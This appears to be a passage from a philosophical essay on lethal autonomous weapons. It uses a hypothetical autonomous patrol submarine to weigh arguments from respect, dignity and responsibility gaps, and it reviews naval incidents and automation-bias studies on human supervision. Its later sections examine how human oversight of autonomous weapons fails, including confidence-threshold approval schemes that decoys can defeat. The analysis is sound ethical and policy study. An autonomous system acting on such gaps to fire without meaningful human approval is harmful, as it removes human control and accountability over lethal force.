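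Suppose a crewed submarine had been in the area. Its torpedo officer would have known the frigate's bearing, range and speed, and probably its class, but not the crew's names, how many were conscripts, or which of them hated the war. If he could fire and still treat them as persons, respect cannot require knowing them individually. He could only have regarded them as the crew of an enemy warship, and the officer who launched the patrol submarine could regard them the same way before it sailed.

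Unlike her, he would have had that particular ship in mind. Asaro's argument relies on this difference, but Sparrow has already granted that the difference does not rule out a relation of respect, so his case against the patrol depends on convention.

It is unclear whose convention should count. Madock reads Sparrow as meaning the understanding that the two sides in the relationship share, which here would be the officer and the frigate's crew. Both belong to a profession long accustomed to mines and moored torpedo launchers, and they may see little difference between those weapons and the submarine. If the general public's understanding counts, the surveys support Sparrow's argument somewhat more. But most of the public has never heard of moored torpedo launchers, so the lack of protest about them does not show that people would find them respectful.

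The reasons for sending the machine also affect what the act expresses. A navy might use an autonomous submarine because its planners think enemy sailors are not worth a captain's time. The dead sailors' families would be right to resent that contempt. Another navy might use one because the last two crews it sent to the area never came back. It could test the software carefully, limit the patrol to waters where warships are easy to recognise, and tell the enemy afterwards where their ship sank. Most people would probably find this less disrespectful, even though the weapon is the same. If they are right, the disrespect depends on how and why a navy uses the weapon, so it is hard to argue that the weapon is evil in itself.

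## Does killing by machine violate human dignity?

Sparrow's argument is about how an attacker relates to the person he attacks, and it would no longer hold if people stopped finding killing by machine disrespectful. Many critics of autonomous weapons appeal instead to dignity, meaning the worth that every person has as a person, which does not depend on convention. If killing by machine violates that worth, it would be wrong even if everyone got used to it.

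But if people keep this worth whatever happens to them, it is unclear how a torpedo could damage it. Amanda Sharkey discusses the same puzzle about concentration camps in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). People say that the guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, although the prisoners were still worth as much as anyone else. One solution is to distinguish a worth that nobody can lose from a standing or self-respect that humiliation can destroy. Violating someone's dignity in the first sense means treating them as if they lacked that worth. This brings dignity very close to respect, so anyone making the dignity argument needs to identify a wrong that Sparrow has not already described.

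### What a machine cannot understand

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a University of Pretoria lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should hold the power of life and death at all. The second question also applies to people whom the law allows an attacker to kill. Combatants lose their protection from attack, but Heyns argues that they keep their other rights, including a right to dignity. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights states that right explicitly, and the African Commission reads the right to life as protecting a "dignified life", not only biological survival.

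According to Heyns, a machine violates this right because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. It reduces its targets to ones and zeros, so that one death is indistinguishable from the next. The victim also cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns admits that most people attacked in modern war have no real chance to make such an appeal, but he thinks the hope of mercy matters and that autonomous weapons remove it. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety when he could have shot it down.

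Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes largely the same case and quotes Heyns at length. It argues that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it, which must include someone who understands the value of a life and considers the victim's worth. No software can do this, so even a weapon that never made a mistake would violate dignity. The report also argues that developers turn possible victims into data points long before any attack, when no life-or-death decision is pressing, and that the amount of data some AI systems need for training makes this worse.

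The point about mercy supports two arguments. The first is about results. People sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them shoot, so a machine that always shoots when it lawfully can will kill some people whom a human would have spared. Lucas's performance standard does not measure this restraint, because a captain who lets a lawful target go complies with the law no better than a machine that sinks it. Giving the machine stricter rules could meet this objection, however. The second argument is that the process itself wrongs the victim, even if a human would also have fired. The claim about dignity depends on this second argument.

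### Which idea of dignity?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that critics of autonomous weapons use the concept of dignity too broadly. According to Sharkey's summary of Birnbacher's 2016 chapter, he complains that people apply the word to the human species as a whole, to morality in general, or merely to express revulsion. He would restrict it to individuals and to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. Torture clearly violates such rights, but Birnbacher does not accept that an autonomous weapon demeans its victims just because a machine made the choice.

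He does think that these weapons could violate the dignity of civilians, who would live in dread of an unpredictable machine that may not tell them from fighters. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though a conscript on the frigate might not have that choice. But the frigate's crew would dread a crewed submarine as much as the patrol submarine, since they cannot see either and would probably not know which was hunting them. Remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread on land.

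Other accounts of dignity have a similar problem. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, considered two of them in a 2018 post on the Red Cross blog. In the first, influenced by Immanuel Kant, dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own lives. Killing someone against his will attacks that dignity, but a missile or an air strike does so as much as a robot. In the second, dignity is a high rank that all humans share, so perhaps it is degrading to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that death from a virus or an animal would then violate dignity too.

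The account based on rank can survive that objection. A shark that kills a swimmer does not violate his dignity, but an emperor who has a prisoner thrown to lions plausibly violates the prisoner's, because a person has arranged for an animal to kill him. A navy also arranges for its submarine to kill. However, much of the degradation in the lions case comes from the spectacle, and the comparison assumes that the machine is itself a killer and not a tool, which Sparrow doubted.

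Sharkey adds an account based on Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities a person needs for a life worthy of dignity, such as living to a normal age and moving about freely. Autonomous weapons threaten several of these capabilities, but all torpedoes do too. Of the accounts she compares, the claim that a machine cannot value the lives it takes comes closest to applying only to autonomous weapons. She concludes that these weapons violate dignity but are not unique in doing so, and that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone. She is more convinced by the argument that the weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.

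Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists, recommend the reverse in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They want the argument from dignity to come before the argument from civilian casualties, which they warn better technology could make obsolete. The casualty argument also implies that killing combatants by machine is acceptable, and it might lead governments to permit the weapons wherever civilians are rare, for example on the high seas. The dignity argument covers combatants because they have dignity too. Some critics complain that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are also vague, and the law of war uses both.

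That reply only partly succeeds. A vague concept can still be useful if people agree about the clear cases, and nearly everyone agrees that torture violates dignity. But people disagree about whether killing a lawful target by machine does. Rosert and Sauer also recommend dignity because the public's reaction to these weapons is mostly visceral. That may make dignity a good slogan, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

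### Targets as data

Image-recognition software takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel as numbers. It looks for features that it learned from labelled examples, then outputs a category and a confidence percentage. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that a person whom a weapon selects in this way becomes a statistical object. The basis for killing him may have little to do with who he is, how he behaves or what he intends.

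This is a serious worry about software that looks for insurgents in a town, which might infer hostility from someone's movements or contacts. Renic and Schwarz think the problem is worse there than in recognising enemies in uniform. Recognising a frigate is more like recognising a uniform, because the software does not have to guess what anyone aboard intends.

People on a crewed submarine also work with data, mostly lines on a sonar screen. The captain knows that "frigate" means a ship full of people, but so did the officer who launched the patrol submarine. The patrol submarine's software may not represent people at all, so it's a little odd to say that it reduces the frigate's crew to data. Someone might find leaving them out even worse, but a homing torpedo's mechanism does that too.

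In *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015), Patrick Lin, a philosopher who testified at a UN meeting on these weapons, asks why a clean shot from a machine would be less dignified than a messy death at the hands of a person. He argues that nobody requires a bullet, a guided missile or a military dog to show respect. Few soldiers think about their enemy's moral worth each time they shoot, and some act out of hatred. Lin grants that a soldier could act for the right reasons and that a machine never can, but he thinks this makes it a mistake to hold the machine to a human standard.

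Renic and Schwarz answer that the challenge to dignity comes from how the attacker selects the target, not from what the weapon does to the body. Heyns could likewise say that he is judging the people who set up the process, not the machine. It doesn't matter that a bullet can't respect life, because the person who fires it has already made the decision.

Shells, mines and blockades are a harder problem for the dignity argument, because attackers who use them often don't know who will die either. A blockade that cuts off food and medicine kills slowly, mostly people who are already weak, and the admiral who orders it neither chooses them nor learns their names. It would be strange to say that a sailor killed by the patrol submarine suffered a greater indignity than a child who starved. A defender of the dignity argument can condemn all of these methods or accept that an attacker may respect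 dignity without considering each victim. If he accepts that, the officer's decision at launch might be enough to respect the dignity of the people the submarine kills.

Heyns requires human deliberation at some point in the process leading to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot. He might accept a weapon that enters a building and kills a commander whom a human has identified, if it strikes soon after release and within a confined space. He would also accept a machine that a human can override in time. The patrol submarine meets neither condition, because it attacks a ship that nobody identified, on day 19, when nobody can intervene. But closeness in time and space is a matter of degree, and it is hard to see why an attack on day 19 would violate a person's dignity if an attack on day 1 would not.

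### Kahn's alternative to prohibition

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn (2022) accepts that these weapons raise a concern about dignity but denies that dignity always forbids them. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position and whose only available soldiers would probably attack civilians. A very advanced machine would accurately tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to send the machine, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. Under this view, which he calls "Weak Restrictionism", whether dignity permits the use of an autonomous weapon depends on the situation and on how good the technology is. He thought that the machines existing at the time were seldom, if ever, good enough.

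Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that killing by machine expresses contempt. He compares it to a university sending a robot to exterminate the rodents in a derelict building. Nobody minds that the robot decides which rodents to kill, but using such a robot on people seems to treat them as vermin. Kahn replies that some violations of dignity are worse than others. Torture, rape and slavery violate what he calls basic dignity, because they damage a person's ability to direct his own life. He counts a failure to protect civilians as a violation of this kind and contempt for a combatant as a lesser one, so he puts protecting civilians first.

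Kahn admits that he states this ranking "rather dogmatically", but it seems right in the case he describes. The combatants will be under attack whichever method the officer chooses, and the civilians may survive if she chooses the machine.

Kahn's view supports autonomous weapons less at sea than on land. If there are no civilians in the patrol area, the submarine's accuracy protects nobody's basic dignity, so dignity gives the navy no reason to use it, and any contempt its use expresses for the frigate's crew is a reason not to. The navy could still point to the safety of its own sailors, but that is a different kind of reason from the one Kahn gives. His argument is much stronger in a strait full of ferries and merchant ships, where a machine might prevent terrible mistakes.

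### What happens to the people who kill

Heyns thinks that autonomous weapons also threaten the dignity of the side that uses them. He argues that dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and answer for them, and that people give this up when machines kill in their name. Rosert and Sauer argue that a whole society may lose basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed.

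Renic and Schwarz offer the most detailed account of how this might happen. They start from psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on mass violence, which describes three processes that weaken people's usual inhibitions. Authorisation lets someone feel that responsibility lies with a higher authority. Routinisation breaks the killing into small technical tasks, so he seldom has occasion to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human, and also makes the killer part of a system, so that he no longer acts on his own judgement. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, partly because operators tend to defer to a computer that seems to have better information than they do.

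This danger seems plausible for the navy in the patrol case. The officer may lie awake thinking about who will die the first time she sends out a submarine, but by the fortieth she may treat the launch as routine paperwork. The captain of a crewed submarine can also become hardened, but he is there when the torpedo hits and may hear the ship break up.

The historical evidence is less helpful to critics of autonomous weapons in particular. Renic and Schwarz discuss the American use of body counts in Vietnam, which rewarded units for killing, and the later drone programme, which Barack Obama said had started to create "the illusion that it is not war". Humans decided to fire in both cases, and that did not prevent the damage. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the problem is older than autonomous weapons but say that the new technology accelerates it. Nobody has yet observed a navy that kills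 this way for long enough to test that prediction. Some defenders predict the opposite, that the machines will spare military personnel the moral injury of killing.

If Renic and Schwarz are right, the harm to the officer's character is a reason for her navy to avoid the weapon, but that harm does not by itself explain how the navy wronged the people on the frigate.

### Two sailors

Suppose a crewed submarine torpedoes and sinks a frigate, and an autonomous submarine does the same to an identical frigate. Both attacks are lawful and come without warning, and a sailor asleep on each ship dies in the same way. Heyns concedes in a footnote that the method of death is the same in such cases, and that the only difference is whether a human or a machine decided to use it.

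The second sailor did not suffer more pain or fear than the first. He may have missed a chance of mercy, because the captain of the crewed submarine could have let the first frigate go, but that chance cannot be what dignity requires. If captains spare one lawful target in a thousand, engineers could program the autonomous submarine to spare one in a thousand at random. The second sailor would then have had the same odds as the first, but hardly anyone would think this restored his dignity.

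Heyns also suggests that knowing a machine might kill you affects your dignity while you are alive. But both sailors went to sea knowing that the enemy had autonomous submarines, and neither knew which kind of submarine would attack him, so any loss of dignity from that knowledge was the same for both.

The remaining difference is that someone considered whether to sink the first frigate with its crew aboard, and nobody did for the second. If the wrong lies in that difference, it depends on how the captain made his decision. A captain who fired out of habit, or who enjoyed it, did not consider the first sailor's worth either. By Human Rights Watch's account, a killing undermines dignity if the killer ignores the victim's worth, so this captain violated the first sailor's dignity too. The officer ashore may have thought harder about the people her submarine would kill than this captain did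 about the people he killed.

A defender could answer that the captain was at least able to consider the crew, and that the second sailor was entitled to an attacker with that ability. This is coherent, but it is very close to Asaro's view that a human has to judge each use of force, and it has the same difficulty explaining why unused judgement matters to the person who dies. If the complaint is instead that the attack treated the second sailor as worthless, it is Sparrow's argument about respect. The appeal to dignity explains why either wrong would be serious, but it does not seem to identify a third.

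Now suppose each frigate also carries ten civilian engineers, and sinking it is important enough that their deaths would not be legally excessive. The engineers have a stronger complaint than the sailors because they are not themselves lawful targets. If the captain of the crewed submarine knew they were aboard, he had to decide that sinking this ship was worth ten civilian lives. The autonomous submarine could at most apply a preset limit of the kind Schmitt and Thurnher describe, such as up to fifteen civilian deaths for a frigate.

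Heyns and Lin cite a ruling that seems to condemn this kind of calculation. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned in part that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the passengers, whom the law treated as part of the aircraft. Heyns thinks part of the problem was that the legislature had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that certain people could lawfully be killed.

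But the law left the final decision to the minister, who would have known about the particular aircraft and its passengers. The ruling therefore does not show that a human decision at the time of the attack protects dignity. If the ruling applied to war, it would seem to forbid the captain from knowingly killing the engineers as well.

The engineers on the second frigate can still object to the fixed limit without relying on the ruling. Whoever set the limit decided what ten civilian lives were worth without knowing which ship the civilians would be on, what it was doing or whether the attack could wait until they had left. A captain who knew these things might have made the same decision, but he would have had to consider these particular people. If he did not know they were aboard, he did not consider them any more than the machine did, and the engineers on both frigates have the same complaint.

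## Responsibility and the human supervisor

Suppose that on day 19 the patrol submarine sinks a hospital ship instead of a frigate. The engineers had tested the software carefully, the officer had no reason to doubt it, and nobody decided to attack a hospital ship. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the deaths because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did.

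Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that such gaps in responsibility make it wrong to send highly autonomous weapons to war. Many people hope to avoid the gaps by having a human supervise each attack. This helps only if the supervisor can make a real decision, and in several naval accidents the people in charge of a weapon were not in a position to make one.

### Why someone must be responsible

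Sparrow holds that people can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths. He means moral and legal responsibility rather than causal responsibility alone, which even a faulty fuse can have.

One of Sparrow's reasons is an early version of his argument from respect. The least we owe an enemy, he writes, is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to take his life. If nobody does, we treat him "like vermin". The enemy's relatives also have a right to learn who killed him and why. Sparrow's other reason concerns the rules of war, which govern how people behave. Nobody can apply the rule of distinction to an attack without knowing whose act it was, and courts could not try anyone for war crimes without identifying the people behind them.

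Sparrow rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills, not whenever it causes an accident for which nobody is to blame. He thinks antipersonnel mines fail this test because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. That reason seems insufficient, because we can hold an officer who lays mines across a footpath responsible for the deaths even though she did not know who would walk there. By the same reasoning, we may be able to hold whoever launches the patrol submarine responsible for the people it kills.

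### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft's software correctly recognises the surrender and has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or even revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try for the aircraft's attack.

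The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

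Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but finds it odd for one that its makers advertise as smart. If autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less reliable, but their supporters claim the opposite. He concludes that autonomy must mean that the machine really chooses its targets, so its orders influence what it does but don't determine it. The more this is true, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

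The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish or reward them, and Sparrow argues that punishment has to make its object suffer in a way that could move us to pity. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot should it turn out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it in a soldier's place would still put a person in danger.

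Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander does not fully control him, but he doesn't understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects sophisticated machines to remain in this middle position for the foreseeable future. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A weapon is wrong to use if its nature typically leaves nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the people it kills.
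2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its makers nor its commander control its choices, so it is unjust to hold them responsible.
3. Nobody can punish a machine, so a machine cannot be responsible either.
4. There is no other candidate.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

A navy could rule that the commander is always responsible. Sparrow replies that this would replace one injustice with another, because the navy would sometimes punish an officer for something she could not control.

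### Replies to the argument

Many people would answer that the commander knew the risk. If the officer in the patrol case read that the software misidentifies one ship in 500 and launched the submarine anyway, she is responsible for taking that chance. Sparrow's own comparison supports this answer. When a child soldier kills villagers, we blame the adult who armed him, and the adult's lack of control over the child is one reason arming him was so wrong.

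But being responsible for a risk differs from being responsible for a massacre. If the risk was reasonable, the officer did nothing wrong, and the deaths on the hospital ship are an accident of the kind Sparrow allows. A captain who honestly mistakes the ship for a frigate may not be to blame either, but he can explain his mistake, while the officer can explain only why she trusted the submarine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's point the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, but the families want an explanation as well as punishment. If no human considered the ship, that explanation may have to come from engineers reading a log.

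Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time, and shows at most that none of them can fairly bear all of it. After an airliner crashes, investigators often find that the manufacturer, the airline, the regulator and the pilot each did something wrong. A navy could likewise divide responsibility among the developers, the testers, the admiral who approved the submarine and the officer who launched it, and Lucas's precepts on liability and negligence already assign some of these duties. Sharing responsibility works well when each person fell short, but it doesn't help when everyone met their duties and the machine still did something terrible, which is the case Sparrow has in mind.

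Some philosophers propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The families of those killed would then have someone to hold responsible, and the arrangement seems less unfair than Sparrow's dilemma suggests because the volunteer agreed to it. But agreement cannot transfer guilt. A father who promises to pay for any window his son breaks is liable for the cost, but he did not break the window. Similarly, an admiral who signed such a promise could owe compensation or his resignation, but it would be strange to convict him of murder.

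The most damaging objection concerns whether the machine really chooses. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument and some related ones are flawed, and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The second and third steps above are certainly in tension, because the machine has to choose in a sense strong enough to break the link between the officer and the victims, but not strong enough to make the machine itself responsible. Child soldiers show that this is possible, but a child has beliefs, desires and a will, and it is doubtful that software for classifying sonar contacts has any of them.

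In 2016 Sparrow accepted that his argument needs a richer notion of autonomy than the one he then used to define these weapons. He had already granted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that existing systems are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The patrol submarine seems to belong with these existing systems. It is complex and sometimes behaves unexpectedly, but it has no ends of its own that could compete with the officer's, so his argument doesn't clearly apply to it.

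A gap in responsibility can still arise in practice. The officer may know too little about the software to judge its risks, the developers may know too little about the war, and each may assume that the other has checked. A navy can address this by training people, keeping records, assigning duties and putting someone in a position to stop a bad attack.

### What a supervisor needs

When Sparrow was writing *Killer Robots*, the manager of a US Army robotics programme assured him that a human would approve every decision to fire. Sparrow agreed that this would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, but noted that a version of it returns if the human relies on a machine to interpret the situation. He described research on fighter cockpits in which a computer would interpret the radar data and show the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it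 is unclear how much of the decision was his.

Asaro also thinks that a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. The person who verifies the target and starts the attack needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. Asaro writes that someone with little training, whose job is to press a button for each target listed on a screen, "may be no better than an automaton".

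Asaro adds that we usually blame people less for decisions they made in a hurry, under extreme stress or without the facts. He considers it irresponsible for a navy to design a system that puts its supervisors in this position. Giving a supervisor a badly designed job can therefore make the responsibility problem worse, because the supervisor can be blamed for a decision they could not have made well.

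Two American cruisers equipped with Aegis have shot down aircraft they should not have fired on. In both cases a captain decided to fire, so neither was an accident with an autonomous weapon, but both show what happens to Asaro's conditions in combat.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner climbed slowly along a civilian air corridor. The ship's computers recorded this correctly, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misread the data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them at high speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard.

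Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between becoming aware of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rogers was also commanding a gun battle during that time.

His information was bad because his officers repeatedly misread the correct figures on their screens and passed on their mistaken conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that at least one other American ship nearby had the same data and interpreted it correctly. A simple program that compared the aircraft's speed and climb with those of an attacking fighter might have produced a warning against firing. The case therefore helps supporters of Lucas's performance standard.

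Accountability was weak too. Human beings made every decision and 290 civilians died, but officially no American was to blame. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the mistakes did not come from negligence and nobody in the Navy would face disciplinary action. Carlucci also had an administrative censure withdrawn. The Navy planned to modify the displays and test operators psychologically.

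This outcome is uncomfortably close to Sparrow's responsibility gap, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. However, investigators could question the crew and compare their answers with the ship's recordings. The comparison mattered because Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the inquiry corrected him on all three points. An autonomous weapon could record its sensor data equally well, but investigators would have no witnesses to explain what they had expected to see.

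### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the American ships after an American strike. Two Super Hornet fighters were returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. One crew ejected just before the missile hit their aircraft. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

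The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Two systems that should have prevented this had been failing for weeks: Identification Friend or Foe, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16, which shares the positions of friendly forces. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that some had only just come on shift. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing, so the crew had little time to make sense of what appeared on their screens.

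People on the Vincennes misread correct data, while those on the Gettysburg believed a false picture from the ship's systems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who described the latter as an "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working. A more automated ship might have made the same mistake faster, since it would have relied on the same faulty signals.

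The strike group's battle watch captain was a second layer of supervision. He could have ordered the cruiser to stop, which put him on the loop in much the same way as a person who supervises an autonomous weapon. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute. A power to intervene is of little use if the weapon can fire before the supervisor understands what is happening.

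Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on people he did not name, so his account calls for some caution. According to Eyer, one operator received a friendly reply from the jet. Another recognised it from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer also says that the ship's missile system automatically challenges each target and will not fire at one that gives a valid friendly reply. If so, the system failed to catch the kind of mistake that the crew had good reason to expect it to catch.

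Asaro's condition on training was also not met. TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes. It also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who might have corrected the captain did not do so firmly enough.

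This time the Navy held people responsible. The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The captain lost his command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risks that had built up in the strike group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which affected many other ships.

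The investigation is a fairly good example of shared responsibility, but it also shows a weakness of that idea. The Navy concealed the names and penalties of those it punished, so outsiders cannot judge whether it divided the blame fairly. Eyer recalls that staff officers used to call a ship's commander "the sacrificial captain", since blaming one person discourages further questions. A navy could blame the supervisor of an autonomous weapon for the same reason.

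### When Phalanx fired

Phalanx leaves people much less to do. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody on the Jarrett had decided to fire that burst, and it was over before anyone could have stopped it. The crew had made the decision that mattered earlier, when they left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship close by.

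In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx gun against a target that an American A-6 aircraft was towing. The gun hit the aircraft, and both of its crew ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear. He had time because it was an exercise, but he also needed to know which object the gun would attack once he released it.

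The two accidents call for different remedies. The Jarrett's crew could not have approved each burst in time, so they needed better rules about when to switch the gun to automatic. On the Yūgiri, approving each shot was practical, and the mistake was the decision to approve.

### Deference to automated advice

A supervisor with enough time may still fail to question the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students carried out a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was usually but not always right. Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3 per cent. Students followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted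 it.

The same psychologists later found that students made fewer such errors if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports Asaro's inclusion of accountability among his conditions, because accountability gives supervisors a reason to check the machine, as well as giving others someone to question afterwards.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new weapon might therefore make its supervisors more likely to trust it too much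 than no course at all. But the students and members of the public in these experiments lacked a warship crew's training and did not face the same danger, so the exact figures may not apply to a real ship.

Deferring to the machine can also be sensible. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks on ships it has classified as enemy warships, and 990 of these classifications are right. A supervisor judges each ship for himself and is right 95 per cent of the time. If he vetoes every attack he disagrees with, he will stop nine or ten of the ten wrongful attacks, but also about 50 lawful ones. When he disagrees with the machine, he will be wrong about five times out of six. His superiors will notice the targets that escaped, and he may learn to approve attacks even when he disagrees with the machine.

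The veto may still be worth having, because a navy can usually survive missing 50 frigates more easily than it can justify sinking ten ferries. But the calculation assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If he sees only the word "frigate" and a confidence score, he has no basis for disagreeing, so his approval adds nothing. To be useful, he needs information that the machine has not interpreted, such as a photograph or a report from another ship.

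### A weapon that has to ask

Suppose the navy changes the patrol submarine so that it needs the officer's approval before it fires. On day 19 it finds the frigate, comes up to raise an antenna, sends her what it has detected and waits for her reply. If she receives a clear image and has ten minutes to study it, she can meet most of Asaro's conditions, and she might even notice survivors from a sunken ferry on the frigate's deck.

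Requiring an officer's approval before an autonomous submarine attacks sacrifices some of its stealth and speed. The submarine's signal may reveal its position, the enemy may jam the reply, and the target frigate may sail out of range while the officer is deciding. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that such drawbacks would gradually push humans out of the loop. He expected combat to become too fast for human decisions in some settings, especially in the air, and thought that once one country had weapons that could attack without approval, its rivals would have a strong incentive to build them too. His prediction doesn't make removing humans permissible, but it is a reason to doubt that a rule requiring approval would survive a long war between well-matched navies.

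On the surface, where a communications link is easier to maintain, one person can still have too many vessels to supervise. Sparrow and Lucas describe American software that lets one person oversee several uncrewed boats as they swarm to intercept an enemy vessel. If each of twelve boats needs a decision every ten minutes, the supervisor has 50 seconds for each decision, provided he does nothing else.

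One compromise is for the submarine to request permission only when its confidence in a classification falls below a threshold, say 95 per cent. Sparrow's doubt that an unreliable machine would request help when it needed it is a serious objection here. The scheme works only if the confidence scores are accurate, so that about 95 of every 100 ships with a score of 95 per cent are warships. Engineers can check this for ships like those in their test data. But an unfamiliar ship may happen to get a high score, and an enemy decoy is designed to get one, so the submarine would not request permission in those cases.

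Raising the confidence threshold for firing without human approval helps only up to a point. If the submarine must surface for approval whenever its confidence in a target is below 99.9 per cent, it will surface almost as often as if approval were always required, and it will still fire without approval at a decoy that scores higher.

People have the same difficulty. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not ask for help because they did not know their equipment was failing. But others in their group knew more. By Eyer's account, someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, though not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. An autonomous submarine that keeps silent has no one who could interrupt it.

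### People under machine direction

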